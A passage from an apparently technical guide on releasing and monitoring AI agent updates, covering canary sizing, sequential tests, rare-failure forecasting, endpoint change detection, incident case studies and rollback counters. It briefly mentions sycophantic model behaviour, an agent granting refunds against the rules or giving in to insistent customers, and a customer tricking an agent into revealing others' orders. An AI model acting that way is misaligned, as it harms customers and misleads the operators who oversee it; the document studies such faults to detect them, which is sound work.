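A hundred agents handle 5,000 tasks a day, so a canary of 1% might seem large enough. But tasks from one agent are not fully independent. An agent may serve the same region every day and carry the same faulty memory from one task to the next, so its failures tend to cluster. If *k* agents each handle *m* tasks, and *r* is the correlation between two tasks of the same agent, they provide as much evidence as

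*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent tasks. This is the *effective* number of tasks. As *m* grows, it approaches *k*/*r* and never exceeds it. With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the canary's size matters much more than its duration:

| Agents in each group | Effective tasks after 1 day | After 10 days | Limit, however long the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 2,900 | 3,900 | 4,000 |
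| 400 | 5,800 | 7,700 | 8,000 |

A group of 100 agents can never supply the 3,800 tasks, a group of 200 needs more than eight days, and a group of 400 can supply them within a day. The retailer can estimate the true correlation from release 41's records before it chooses a size. A 1% canary would still catch a fault that made 10% of all tasks fail, so it could serve as a short step before the group of 400.

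The fault in the original example is much smaller, adding one failure per thousand tasks. Detecting that rise, from 2% to 2.1%, takes about 315,000 independent tasks in each group. Even if the retailer split the fleet in half, each half would provide at most 100,000 effective tasks, so this comparison would probably never reveal the fault.

The retailer could instead run both releases on every agent and pick one at random for each customer. Each agent would then serve as its own control, which removes most of the effect of clustering. The comparison would still need about 630,000 tasks, more than the fleet handles in a day, and half of all customers would get release 42 before anyone knew it was safe. The two releases would also share each agent's memory, so a bad note left by release 42 could make release 41 fail. Rerunning a day's recorded tasks on both releases can detect the same fault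 without involving customers. A canary is better at finding large faults that tests missed than at measuring small ones.

### Looking at the results early

Staff want to stop a bad release quickly, so they check the canary's results many times. A significance test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if they check once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Every additional check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. With ten evenly spaced checks, two identical releases will show a "significant" difference at least once about 19% of the time.

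Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix kept repeating statistical tests designed for a single use, which can produce so many false alarms that people stop trusting the canary. Waiting until the planned end of the test is statistically safer, but any serious fault harms users in the meantime.

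A *sequential test* keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often staff look. The Netflix method estimates, for each group, what share of measurements falls below any given value, such as the share of videos that start within two seconds. It adds an error margin to each estimate and raises an alarm when the two groups' margins no longer overlap at some value. For *n* measurements and an accepted risk *α*, the margin for one group is

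- √(ln(2/*α*) / 2*n*) if staff look once
- 0.85 √((ln(1 + ln *n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*)) / *n*) if they look as often as they like

With 5,000 measurements and a risk of 5%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for a single look and 3.9 for unlimited looks. Narrowing the margin for unlimited looks to 1.9 points takes about 21,000 measurements. A test that allows looks at any time therefore needs about four times as much data when the difference is small, but it can stop almost at once when the difference is large.

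In one canary, a Netflix release made videos take longer to start after viewers pressed play. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, with a 1% risk of a false alarm. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's older tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

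The test compares all the measurements instead of only the average, because a release can leave the average delay unchanged while a few users wait much longer. Developers also choose the largest difference they would consider harmless, and the test of a good release ends once it can rule out anything larger.

The retailer mainly wants to compare counts of failures. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test that allows for traffic that rises and falls during the day. A simpler option is to plan four checks and require enough evidence at each to limit the risk of a false alarm to 1.25%, so that the total risk cannot exceed 5%. With either method, the retailer has to account for the clustering of failures within agents, or it will count dozens of related failures from one agent as independent evidence.

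Netflix could detect its faults in seconds because its software automatically reports failed playbacks. But when an agent grants a refund against the rules, it reports a success, and the retailer discovers the mistake only when someone grades the conversation.

### Failures too rare to appear in a canary

Suppose the canary completes 5,000 independent tasks and never reveals one customer's address to another. If the true rate of such leaks is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% only when *p* is above about 3 in 5,000. So the true rate could still be about 3 leaks in 5,000 tasks, or 300 a day across the fleet. To rule out more than one leak a day with 95% confidence, the retailer would need 1.5 million independent tasks without a leak, which would take all 10,000 agents at least three days.

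Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tasks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a request that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if repeated often enough. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate, for each one, the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
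2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such high-scoring requests are.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 produces a leak in 0.1% of tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces a leak in 1%. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will produce a leak in about 5% of tries, and the worst in 100,000 in about 13%.

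Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this task, some with only 100 test requests, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

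An operator can use an estimate that is accurate within a factor of ten to decide whether to worry, but not to predict how many customers will be affected. The method also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, and because it relies on ten data points, one unusual sample can distort the result. Estimating tiny probabilities by repetition takes many samples, so in most of their experiments the researchers calculated the probability of particular harmful words directly from the model. The probability of an address leak that involves several tool calls can't be calculated this way.

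*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then samples from the altered version and corrects for the increase. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request. The retailer could try this because it holds the weights, but a business that rents a model could not. For such businesses, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes using a second model to help generate the test prompts.

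None of these methods would reveal a failure that occurs only in situations missing from the sample. To prevent a harm that must not happen even once, the retailer needs a limit outside the model, such as a customer database that lets each agent read only one customer's address at a time.

### How long to wait and when to advance

A *soak period* is a fixed wait at one stage of a release before moving to the next. The retailer's 400 canary agents handle enough tasks in a day for the main comparison, but some faults take longer to appear. An agent may store misleading notes that cause trouble only when the customer returns, and a customer may dispute a refund several days after the conversation. A week-long soak also covers the usual pattern of requests for each day of the week.

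Staff should agree on the conditions for advancing the release before they see any results. Lonkar recommends that every canary have an explicit stop condition and a named authority who can stop it. The operator should record the hashes of both releases, the start and end times, the number of tasks, the measurements, any alarms, and the reason for any rollback. The candidate must not change itself during the canary, because staff would then be monitoring a different agent from the one they tested.

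Nubank monitors customer ratings, the share of requests resolved without human help, transfers to human staff, and errors. Tracking several measures is safer than relying on one, which can favor a bad update. OpenAI found this when users in a trial preferred its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A measure can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. For one Nubank agent, the share of requests resolved without human help was 1.5 percentage points lower than for the version it replaced. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to temporary failures in calls to the model.

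The retailer might advance release 42 only if the whole soak period has passed, the failure rate is no more than half a percentage point higher than the control group's, and staff have found no serious privacy or payment error. The half-point limit should apply to the top of the margin of error, not to the observed difference. Otherwise a very small canary could pass because there was too little data to show a fault.

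The retailer's plan takes at least 16 days, so a team that releases updates every week would have to either bundle changes together, which makes faults harder to trace, or shorten the stages for changes that look minor but may not be. The plan would also delay urgent fixes, so those need a faster path that still has stages.

Anthropic has adopted a fixed wait for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would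 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait by about two months.

This reverses the usual order, in which a company's own staff use a release before anyone else. The stated aim is to slow development, but the two-week wait could also work as a soak period, giving people time to notice bad behavior in a model before that model helps train its successor.

### Three faults in Claude Code in March and April 2026

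Tests and internal use can miss problems, as they did with three changes to Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the model weights had not changed, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made answers much faster and only slightly worse, and Anthropic explained the change to users inside the program. Many soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company restored high effort. It had measured the effect correctly but misjudged which trade-off users would prefer.

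On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every step, so that it can build on previous decisions. Anthropic's servers keep recently used text in a cache, which makes it cheaper to process again. After an hour the text is no longer cached, so the company decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made Claude Code delete it at every later turn as well, leaving only the most recent block. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner.

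This change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and internal use. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after sitting idle, and two unrelated experiments also hid it. One was a server-side experiment, limited to staff, that changed how messages queued. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they released a fix on April 10. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

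Some people constantly use idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026), a software developer, had 11 Claude Code sessions open at the time of writing and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in recently started ones. A test suite that opens a new session for every task would never test an idle session, and neither would a canary that ended after an hour, however many users it included.

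On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Internal testing had shown no regression, but Anthropic later ran ablations and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after that date.

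The lower effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit came six days after the bug was fixed. Each change affected different users, so their combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, which found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it toward editing first. The audit fits Anthropic's explanation, but it had no control group to separate the effects of the three changes.

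Staged release with random groups would probably have helped most with the deletion bug. Software can easily count cache misses, and a sudden rise among canary users who had resumed old sessions would have pointed to the new code. The length limit would have been harder to catch. Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 independent tasks in each group. A popular product can collect that many quickly, but ordinary coding sessions do not come with a correct answer to grade against. Users on a channel that ran a week behind would have missed the length limit, which lasted four days, but they would probably have received the deletion bug, which Anthropic took 15 days to fix.

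Besides broader evaluations, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. It also said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review. It did not say how long the soak periods would last or how large the first groups would be, so outsiders cannot calculate which faults the new process would catch.

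### Configuration that skips the stages

Many companies release new code in stages but send configuration to every machine at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but not on this kind of file. The file made the program look for a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand.

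Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. On November 18, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that helps its servers identify bots. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file across the network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the program that handles traffic. Many websites were unreachable for about three hours. On December 5, engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled failed for roughly 25 minutes. The company then promised to release configuration in stages, as it already did with code.

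An agent's system prompt, reasoning effort and tool definitions are configuration in this sense, so the retailer should put the single new prompt line in release 42 through the same stages as its retrained model. An urgent fix can go through the stages faster. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers as soon as they loaded it, so running it on a few hundred machines for even ten minutes would have revealed the fault.

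## Detecting a regression after release

An agent release can pass every rollout stage and still cause problems later. Some faults are too rare to show up in a canary group. Others begin after the rollout, when a provider changes its servers or customers bring new kinds of work. Operators therefore have to keep checking for regressions after the whole fleet is running the update.

Operators have little official guidance to follow. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The report catalogs problems but contains no instructions for operators. Participants complained that monitoring lacked trusted standards and agreed baselines, and that logs were scattered across many systems. They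 also left open how often operators should check and how much of the checking can be automated.

### Six signals

An operator can draw on six kinds of evidence:

| Signal | What it catches | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Failed tool calls, abandoned conversations, customers who return with the same request | Minutes to days | Wrong actions that the software records as successes |
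| Escalations to human staff | Requests the agent can no longer handle | Hours | Cases the agent should have passed on but kept |
| User complaints | Faults nobody thought to test for | Hours to weeks | Faults that users like or never notice |
| Scheduled evaluations on live servers | Declines in abilities the suite measures | Up to one interval between runs | Other abilities, and servers the run does not reach |
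| Model graders reading samples | Broken rules in tasks that look successful | Hours | Rare faults, and mistakes the grader would also make |
| Change-detection tests | A provider's unannounced change of model or servers | About a day or longer | Whether the change matters |

Task outcomes take the least effort to collect because the retailer's software already records them. They are also the easiest signal to misread, since a refund granted against the rules counts as a success. Research that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes a more general form of this problem, in which the right answers that staff would need for comparison after release often arrive late, are expensive or do not exist.

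Either a rise or a fall in escalations can be a bad sign. If they double, the agent may have lost an ability. If they halve, it may have improved, or it may be keeping cases it should have handed over. Release 42, with its instruction to use few messages, could plausibly do either. Staff would have to read some of the conversations the agent kept to tell which had happened.

The number of complaints depends partly on who chooses to complain. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The raw number also grows with traffic, but the retailer can still learn from complaints if it counts them per thousand tasks and compares that rate with its usual level.

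In a scheduled evaluation, staff run the same tasks on the live servers every hour or every day, sending them the same way as customers' requests. Because the tasks and the release stay the same, a lasting drop in the score suggests a problem in the infrastructure, such as a faulty server.

A model grader can look for faults that don't show up in outcomes, but it reads only a sample. Suppose a grader reads 5,000 of the retailer's 500,000 daily tasks, catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If release 42 adds one failure per thousand tasks, the grader will flag about 5 new failures that day, along with roughly 100 ordinary failures and 50 good tasks, so nobody would notice the new ones. The retailer would do better to have the grader read every refund and only a sample of everything else.

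The grader also needs to check for sycophancy, which Rao and colleagues treat as a matter of human factors, separate from whether a system still works as intended. A grader that checks only whether the agent solved the problem could miss an agent that gives in whenever a customer insists.

### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

Most of these signals failed to expose the serving faults that Anthropic had in 2025, and users' complaints did much of the work. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimizations, and Anthropic holds them all to strict standards of equivalence, so that users should get the same quality from any of them. Three faults broke that equivalence, although the models' weights had not changed. InfoQ and Anthropic's incident log give the causes and dates:

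| Fault | Cause | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration on TPU servers caused errors while the model generated text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler fault | A hidden bug in the TPU compiler mistranslated the step that finds the most probable next words | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

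According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which went to servers that the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. A load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour of August 31 it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, the user's next messages probably went there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

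The share was much lower among customers who bought the same model elsewhere, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic recognized part of the problem early but took longer to sort out the rest. In a notice from the end of August, quoted by Willison (2025), it dated the decline in Opus 4.1 to between 17:30 UTC on August 25 and 02:00 on August 28. It attributed the decline to a rollout of new serving software, which it had since reversed, and the dates match those of the corrupted output. On September 9, Anthropic's log listed two bugs as resolved. On September 12, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and its final account on September 17 described three bugs. It finished rolling out the fixes by September 18, six weeks after the first misrouted request.

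Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline. *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a task could succeed even though something had gone wrong along the way. The decline was probably also hard to detect because most requests were unaffected. If misrouting cut the success rate of affected requests from 90% to 80%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, which no ordinary evaluation could detect. If 16% were affected, it would fall by 1.6 points, which is still easy to mistake for chance. An evaluation that sent all its tasks over one sticky connection would most likely have reached only healthy servers.

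Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they had were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different chips. In its log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and separate the bugs.

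Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of *unit tests*, which each check one small part of a program. The criticism seems fair for the compiler fault. An automated test could compare the fast search for the most probable words with a slow, exact one, and would find an error before it affected users' answers.

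### One open model, many hosting companies

This kind of variation is normal among companies that sell access to models with public weights. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of such services, covers 19 *endpoints* (addresses at which one company offers one model) for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 16 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of them a compressed version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosting companies differ in the length of text they accept, the protocols they support and how fast they answer. Most charge within 5% of the official price for popular models, so customers can't use price to spot these differences.

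Some companies also alter the model. *Quantization*, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but can make answers worse. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared text from 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with text from Meta's released weights. Eleven of the endpoints produced measurably different text.

Outputs can change without getting worse, and the cause can be innocent. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing only the serving software changed the outputs, even with the same weights and settings. Customers have more reason to be suspicious of resellers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 11 of 24 resold endpoints failed an identity check, including some that advertised GPT-5 but ran GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

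If the retailer moves release 42 from its own servers to a hosting company, it should treat the move as a behavioral update and rerun the regression suite, even if the company promises to serve the same weights.

### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

A business that rents a model cannot inspect the servers, but it can send them the same question repeatedly and look for a change in the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, designed a very cheap way to do this. It uses the *log probabilities* that some providers return with an answer. At each step a model gives every possible token a probability, and the log probability is the logarithm of that number, so a probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69. These values carry more information than the one token the model finally picks. They fluctuate slightly even when nothing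 has changed, because a server's other traffic affects its arithmetic, so the test has to separate a real shift from this noise:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The tester repeats this, for instance ten times, and keeps the results as a reference. Later the tester collects ten more. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value in that reply.
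3. For each token *i*, the tester computes the average log probability in the reference, *a*ᵢ, and in the new replies, *b*ᵢ.
4. The score *S* is the average of |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| over all the tokens.
5. The tester mixes all twenty replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and computes *S* again, many times over. If the model has not changed, the real split should look like any random one. The share of random splits with a score at least as high as the real one is the *p-value*, and a low p-value indicates a change.

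Suppose only two tokens appear. One moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and the other from −1.20 to −1.00, so *S* is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.16. If 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.16, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by retraining them slightly, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They then compared three tests by AUC, the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

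| Test | What it sends | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two tests overlap, so price is the clearer advantage. But the cheap test detected much smaller changes in some experiments, including a single step of retraining. All three tests struggled with LoRA, which retrains a model by adding a small set of new weights.

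Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would produce about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. They therefore compared each day's replies with the previous day's, and reported a change only if the score was both high and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the four companies they asked about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

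The method has limits besides the lack of confirmation. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. A fault in the later step that picks a token, like Anthropic's compiler bug, might leave the reported probabilities unchanged. Hourly checks can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as happened early in Anthropic's misrouting incident, all 24 of a day's checks would reach healthy servers about 82% of the time.

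*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for providers that return only text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the tied tokens. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester samples these prompts 50 times for reference, then sends five of them three times each at every later check.

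On a similar set of altered models, this test reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Border inputs turned up on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they would be harder to use with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which does not accept a custom temperature.

In a 23-day live trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who had pinned the old name would have received the new model without editing anything.

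These tests react to almost any change, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues test only whether an endpoint runs the model it advertises. They offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and record which it chooses. With 20 such situations and 50 tries at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When they added system prompts of the kind that resellers insert, it wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests based on text. Because the test is less sensitive to system prompts, it could miss a harmful change in a provider's hidden prompt.

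*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model substitution that asks about facts a model barely knows, including questions it consistently answers wrong. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms and cost about $0.67 per check for GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it detected the substitution 95% of the time once 15% of requests went to a substitute model.

A business could run a cheap test every hour and, only when that test raises an alarm, run its full regression suite to see whether the change had made its own agent worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends this approach and suggests that providers use the same test internally. The retailer, which runs its own servers, could send "x" directly to each one and look for a server that responds differently from the rest. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing samples of a model's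 text from different dates, proposes that developers share these samples to spread the cost.

### Finding the cause when changes overlap

A retailer that knows its fleet has become worse still has to find out which change to undo. The simplest aid is a dated log of every change, whoever made it, which must include events that nobody regards as a release. At Anthropic, the misrouting began on August 5, but a load-balancing change on August 29 made it twenty times as common. Engineers who looked only for new software from the last days of August could have missed the original fault.

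Dates alone cannot separate changes that arrive together, so the retailer should also record what handled each task. The software can attach the hash of the host's installed-version report to the record of every task, together with the server and the type of chip. Suppose that the retailer has moved half its fleet to release 42, and in the same week has sent half of all requests to a new type of chip, choosing at random in both cases. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to 2.7%. The records show where the failures are:

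| | Old chips | New chips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 41 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.05% |
| Release 42 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 3.35% |
| Both | 2.05% | 3.35% | 2.7% |

The full table shows that the trouble comes almost entirely from running release 42 on the new chips. Someone who compared only the releases or only the chips would blame just one of the two. The retailer could keep release 42 on the old chips while engineers look for the bug.

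These records contain none of the customers' words, so engineers can use them to narrow down a fault before asking to read any conversation. This would not remove the conflict between privacy and diagnosis that Anthropic faced, but engineers would need to read fewer conversations.

The retailer can also keep the canary's control group of 400 agents on release 41 for a month after the others have moved. If both groups get worse at the same time, the cause is probably outside the release, perhaps in a tool supplier's server or a new kind of request. But the control group's customers have to wait for any improvements, and the comparison cannot isolate a change by the model provider that reaches both groups at once. To isolate such a change, a business that rents its model needs a change-detection test or a second provider.

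OpenAI used several of these methods in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had gotten worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. The team changed the program's feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that had handled the conversation. It moved OpenAI's own staff to the setup customers used. It also removed more than 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so nobody can test them all.

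The team then trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on factors such as the program version, operating system, time of day and hardware. These models and separate evaluations on each type of hardware suggested that some older machines gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed those machines. The team also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer.

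### Complaints about declines that did not happen

None of this fully explained the complaints. Tibo reports that the team found no single large fault behind a steady decline. Part of the explanation was that people had begun connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more of their sessions grew so long that the program had to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers quality each time. These users would have seen worse results even if the agent hadn't changed.

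When users complain that an agent has become worse, operators often reply that nothing has changed, and they are sometimes right. Willison observes that reports of declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Chance alone produces many of them. Suppose 100,000 people each give an agent 20 tasks a week, and it fails 10% of the time. In any week, about 1,100 of them will see six or more failures instead of the expected two, so the agent will seem to them at least three times as unreliable as usual. If a few hundred of them posted on the same forum, their posts would look like strong evidence of a regression.

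It is a mistake to dismiss complaints because the operator's own measurements look normal. Anthropic's evaluations missed real faults in 2025, and the company again struggled to distinguish complaints from ordinary variation before it traced the Claude Code problems of 2026. To check a complaint, an operator can, with the user's permission, rerun the task several times on both the current and previous releases and have someone grade the results without knowing which release produced them. If both releases fail equally often, the new release is probably not the cause, though the servers or the user's own machine could be.

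OpenAI's investigation missed a Codex fault that occurred on users' machines. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), an outside developer's account, traces it to a security measure in a version released on October 1, 2025. When Codex started, it silently deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. This made no difference on most computers, but on some, mainly those set up for scientific computing, programs that Codex ran fell back on much slower methods. One test calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. Users saw timeouts and a sluggish agent, with no error message explaining them.

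OpenAI had evaluated every version of the program since 0.40, including the faulty one, but the fault appeared only on computers with particular setups. The fault could not have caused the earliest complaints, which began around September 15, two weeks before the faulty version came out. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

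## Returning the fleet to an earlier version

When a new release misbehaves, its operator usually wants to restore the previous one as soon as possible. But secure update systems refuse to install old versions, because an attacker who installs one can exploit security holes that a later version closed. Kuppusamy and colleagues assumed that attackers have copies of a car manufacturer's earlier releases, since anyone can pose as a car and request each update as it appears.

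### Release counters

Uptane's deployment advice describes two checks that block old software by default. In the first, which TUF also uses, an ECU rejects a signed record if its version number is lower than the last one it accepted. This check does not block a genuine rollback, because the manufacturer's rollback order is a new record with a higher number, even though it names old software.

An attacker who has stolen the Director's keys can get past this check by signing a new order for old software, so the second check uses a *release counter*, a signed number attached to each piece of software. An ECU refuses software with a lower counter than the software it has installed. The attacker cannot raise an old version's counter, because that requires signing with the Image repository's offline keys.

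Software with an equal counter passes the check, so the manufacturer can permit rollbacks in two ways. The simpler way is to never raise the counter, which lets the Director move cars between any two compatible versions. But someone who stole the Director's keys could do the same and choose versions with known security holes, so Uptane advises against it.

Uptane recommends raising the counter only when an ECU must not go back, such as when a release closes a serious security hole. The Director can still switch cars between versions that share a counter. Going back past an increase requires people with offline keys to sign a new record that gives the old version a higher counter. This is slower, and any team that takes over the software has to continue the same numbering. Elsewhere, the same guidance says suppliers should raise the counter with every update they deliver, which, taken literally,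 would make every rollback wait for the offline signers.

Uptane also suggests removing obsolete versions from the Image repository's signed list, so that an attacker cannot choose them. But an operator that removes them too soon will have no earlier version to return to in an emergency.

### Going back from releases 42 and 43

Suppose the retailer adds an online Director to its signing scheme. Releases 41 and 42 both have counter 7. Release 43 fixes a flaw that let a customer trick the agent into showing another customer's orders, so the retailer gives it counter 8.

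| Move | Counters | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| From 42 back to 41 | 7 to 7 | The Director signs a new order |
| From 43 back to 42 | 8 to 7 | Hosts refuse until the offline signers give release 42 counter 8 |
| From 43 to a new release 44 | 8 to 8 | Normal tests and approvals, then an order from the Director |

If release 42 makes mistakes, the Director can send the whole fleet back to release 41 without waiting for anyone to fetch a key. A thief with the Director's keys could later order release 42 again, so the retailer should remove release 42 from the signed list of genuine releases. The offline signers have to make that change, but it can wait until the next working day.

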